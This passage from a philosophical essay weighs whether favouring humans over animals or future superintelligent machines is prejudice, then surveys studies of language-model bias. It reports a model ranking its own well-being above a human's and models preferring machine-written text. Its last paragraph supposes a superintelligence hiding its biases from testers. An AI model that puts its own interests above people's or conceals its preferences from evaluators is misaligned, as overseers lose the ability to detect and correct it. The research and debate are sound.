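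Shelly Kagan, a philosopher at Yale, long accepted Singer's charge but came to doubt it. In "What's Wrong with Speciesism?" (2016), he argues that Singer was too quick to call speciesism a mere prejudice. Many people find it obvious on reflection that a human's pain matters more than an equal pain in an animal. Singer can't dismiss this view just because it rests on intuition, since his own view that suffering matters also rests on intuition at some point.

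Kagan then argues that most people aren't speciesists anyway. Superman comes from Krypton and isn't human, but nobody who learned this would think he mattered only as much as a farm animal. Kagan suggests that people care about whether someone is a person, meaning a being that is rational, self-aware and able to plan its life. He calls this view personism.

Personism has trouble with humans whose cognitive disabilities are so severe that they aren't persons in this sense. Kagan suggests that these humans count for more than animals with similar abilities because they *could* have been persons if an illness or accident hadn't prevented it. He calls this view modal personism. Critics such as Jeff McMahan have asked why it should matter now what somebody could have been. For example, a man who could have been king doesn't have a claim to the throne for that reason.

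Kagan's personism can be used to defend eating chickens and to answer the charge that humans are prejudiced against animals, but it doesn't help a humanist who wants to discount intelligent machines. A conscious superintelligence would be a person in Kagan's sense, just as Superman is, so humans who ignored its interests would be open to the charge of prejudice.

In his 2009 reply to Williams, subtitled "What Do We Owe the Gods?", Julian Savulescu asked what would follow if some beings were above us. He bases moral status on mental capacities rather than on being human. If greater capacities bring higher status, a mind that far exceeded ours might have a higher status than we do. We might then owe it what many people think a dog would owe us if dogs could have duties. The subtitle compares such beings to gods, but believers obey God mostly because they think he made them and is good, whereas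 a superintelligence would not have made us and might not be good.

### The charge in reverse

Humanists can accuse successionists of speciesism too. The Wall Street Journal essay excerpted by Slashdot describes the successionists' theory that silicon and biology are just different materials for consciousness, so digital minds are worth no less than ours. But it also describes a distaste for the human body in their writing, which presents the body as slow, fragile and ready to be discarded. If the material doesn't matter, having a biological body can't count against us.

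A simple test for this kind of bias uses two imaginary cases, a machine of average human intelligence and a woman who has improved her brain until she is as intelligent as the best machine. A successionist who judges by ability should rank the woman with the best machines and the average machine with ordinary people. One who would still rather leave the future to silicon is favouring a kind of thing, and is a speciesist in the extended sense. Guillaume Verdon claims no allegiance to any material, and would pass the test if that claim is sincere.

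Most successionists would probably pass too, by answering that capacities matter morally in a way that species doesn't. On this view, a superintelligence deserves priority because of what it can do, just as a hospital gives the surgeon's job to the person who can operate.

A being's capacities affect which interests it has. A person can want to finish a novel and a hen can't, so killing a person usually takes more away. Singer accepts this, and thinks it isn't speciesist to hold that the life of a self-aware being who plans for the future is more valuable than the life of a being without these capacities. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence with vast plans might lose more by dying than we would, though it might lose less if its makers kept a backup and could restart it.

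But capacities don't make the *same* interest count for more. If a Nobel laureate and a man who never learned to read arrive at a hospital with equally painful burns, the nurse shouldn't give the laureate more morphine. The successionist's comparison with the surgeon doesn't help, since skill is a reason to give someone a job, not the other candidates' property. In 1809 Thomas Jefferson wrote that Isaac Newton's superior understanding hadn't made him lord of anyone else's person or property. Jefferson, who enslaved hundreds of people, didn't live by this, but it is true, and Singer quotes it with approval in *Animal Liberation*.

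Newton also shows why humanists find the successionist's rule so disturbing. If greater intelligence gave machines a better claim to the world than people, it should also give clever people a better claim than less clever ones. The successionist can reply that differences between humans are trivial next to the gap between any human and a superintelligence. That is true of most people, but under this rule even a trivial difference would decide which of two patients got the last ventilator. The differences are also far from trivial for people with severe cognitive disabilities, whom a ranking by intelligence would place below some apes.

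A more promising answer is that moral status has a threshold and doesn't keep rising with intelligence above it. The philosopher Allen Buchanan argued in "Moral Status and Human Enhancement" (2009) that anyone who can respond to reasons and be answerable for what they do is a person, and that doing these things brilliantly doesn't raise their status. This explains why Newton had the same rights as his cook. It also means a superintelligence would have the same status as we do, so a successionist who adopts the threshold to avoid ranking humans against each other can no longer rank machines above humans.

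The successionist could propose a second threshold, above all humans and below the machines, but it is hard to see what ability would mark it. Responding to reasons makes a difference in kind because it lets people make agreements and hold each other to them. Proving theorems a million times faster doesn't seem to change anything so basic. Still, a chimpanzee presumably can't imagine what it lacks either, so humans' inability to think of a higher threshold is weak evidence that there isn't one.

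In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026) find it "suspiciously self-serving" to put humans just above a threshold that gives them priority over every other animal, and then deny that any engineered system could pass a higher one. The warning is fair, but the same suspicion applies to someone who builds machines for a living and claims to have found a threshold that only machines can pass.

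### What do humanists owe to chickens?

Anyone who wants a superintelligence to respect humans has to consider how humans treat less intelligent animals. People kill more than 70 billion chickens a year for meat, most of them after a few weeks in a crowded shed. If a humanist defends this because chickens are stupid, a superintelligence has the same reason to do as it likes with us. Defending it because chickens aren't human has the same problem, since a superintelligence could disregard humans because they aren't machines.

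Her best defence is to say that people have passed the threshold and chickens haven't. That would justify treating a chicken's death as less serious than a person's, but not ignoring the chicken's pain, because being unable to plan for next year doesn't make pain hurt less. Partiality doesn't justify ignoring that pain either, just as it wouldn't justify enslaving conscious machines.

So the consistent humanist thinks that humans may put one another first but may not disregard other creatures' suffering, and that a superior being would have no right to disregard ours. She may have to change her diet to act on this view. A humanist who doesn't can still have good reasons for opposing replacement, just as a thief can correctly object to being stolen from, but she has little standing to call the machines unjust.

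These arguments are about which complaints would be fair, not what a superintelligence would do. One that cared nothing for humans wouldn't treat us any better because we had treated animals well.

### Ants, London and the arithmetic of equal weight

Taking other creatures seriously can also lead to more radical conclusions than most opponents of speciesism want. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong make this point in a review of three recent books on the moral claims of animals and machines. They begin with the principle, common among utilitarians, that a being deserves concern in proportion to its capacity for experiences such as pleasure and pain. Suppose an insect has a millionth of a human's capacity. There are about 10^19 insects, so together they would count for as much as 10^13 humans, more than a thousand times the current human population. Insect welfare might then be humanity's most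 urgent moral concern.

AI could reach the same position through ability. Many philosophers who aren't utilitarians think that beings who can deliberate consciously at least as well as humans deserve at least equal rights. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong think it isn't unreasonable to predict that AI systems will soon be able to do this. If there were a great many such systems, and they wanted things humans also wanted, equal rights could require humans to give up a great deal.

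Jeff Sebo's *The Moral Circle* (2025) takes seriously the ideas that every being with moral status has an equal stake in life and that these stakes add up. Suppose a runaway trolley is heading for two ants, and you can divert it towards a stranger. If both ideas are right, and ants have moral status, you should kill the stranger. Sebo thinks these ideas have a real chance of being correct but doesn't claim to have proved them. He also notes practical reasons to help nearby humans first, such as knowing better how to help them, but these reasons are weak when the ants are right there on the track.

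Singer could reject killing the stranger, because he gives equal weight to equal interests, not to equal lives, and a stranger with friends and plans has far more to lose than two ants. The case of the 10^19 insects is harder for him. That calculation already allows for each insect's interests being tiny, so he would have to dispute the numbers or accept the result.

Another of the books, Jonathan Birch's *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), recommends that people take precautions in proportion to the risk of causing suffering, and that panels of citizens decide what is proportionate. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong reply that no such panel would vote to raze London, although many more animals than people live there and cities kill enormous numbers of animals. They ask what would happen if each species had seats on the panel according to its population, how likely it is to be sentient and how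 sentient it would be. If each insect had a 10% chance of having a millionth of a human's sentience, insects would get about a hundred seats for every human one.

An appeal to caution also doesn't settle whose interests should come first. Fishing may hurt fish, and banning it would certainly hurt people who fish, so "err on the side of caution" could support either policy, depending on which error one fears more. The same is true of machines that may be conscious, since giving them the Earth in case they are would guard against harm to them but not to humans.

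Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong agree that certain familiar principles would give humanity a much lower priority, but they disagree about how to respond. In a draft of the review, they took no stand (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong 2025). In the published version, they say that one of them is tempted to accept that humans don't deserve their usual priority, while the other would rather change the principles.

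I think it is more reasonable to change the principles, specifically the rule for adding up interests. All the insect calculations assume that enough tiny interests can outweigh a human life. Many people believe that numbers count only when the claims are similarly serious. A lifeboat should go to five drowning people before one, but no number of mild headaches would justify letting somebody drown. This view keeps the tiny interests of many insects from outweighing a human life, without giving an insect's pain less weight than an equal pain in a human.

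It doesn't protect them from AI in the same way, because a conscious machine's claim to life might be as serious as ours. If a billion such machines already existed, and either they or a million humans could survive but not both, I don't see how someone who rejected speciesism could simply choose the humans. The kind of loyalty Williams defended might allow it. The best way to avoid having to choose is not to create the billion machines before there is room for them.

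### Do today's AI systems take sides?

Several groups have tested whether language models show biases of this sort. In "AI–AI bias" (2025), Walter Laurito and colleagues, including Jan Kulveit, used a design inspired by studies of job discrimination, in which employers see similar applications under different names. For consumer products, scientific papers and films, they collected descriptions by humans and had a language model write rival ones. They then asked several models, among them GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to choose between the two versions, and put the same choice to a small group of people. The results with GPT-4's descriptions were:

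| Item described | Models preferred the machine's text | People preferred the machine's text |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer products | 89% | 36% |
| Scientific papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

People also tended to prefer the machine's version for papers and films, so part of the effect may be that GPT-4 wrote better summaries. That explanation fits the product results less well, because most people preferred the human's text while the models overwhelmingly preferred the machine's. But the models saw only the text, so they were favoring a style of writing rather than machines as such. Even so, if companies let such models sort job applications, applicants who write their own letters might lose out to those who use a chatbot.

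In a different kind of test, researchers ask models directly about the value of lives. For "Utility Engineering" (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues gave models many choices between pairs of outcomes and worked out which set of priorities best fitted the answers. GPT-4o's answers put its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. This looks more like the bias that humanists fear, but answers to forced choices can depend heavily on the wording, and a model may not act on its questionnaire answers when it has a real task.

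Monika Jotautaitė and colleagues built a 1,003-item test of speciesism toward animals for "Speciesism in AI" (2025). They found that language models were good at recognising speciesist statements but rarely condemned them. The models also often justified harming farmed animals, but refused to justify harming animals that people don't usually farm. They scored as slightly less speciesist than human participants on questionnaires, but were more likely than people to choose to save one human over several animals.

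Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggest that the models may base their preferences on mental ability. The models showed no preference between a human and an animal of equal ability, and they tended to favor the animal when it was more capable. The same rule would put superintelligent machines ahead of people. But the models learned from human writing, including that of Singer and his critics, so their answers may reflect the arguments in that writing more than how the models would act.

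We can learn something from these experiments about systems that companies already use, but very little about a superintelligence. Most of the models tested are now old, and developers can change such preferences with further training, as they have changed many others. A superintelligence might come from different methods, and it would be able to notice its own biases and correct them or hide them from its testers.
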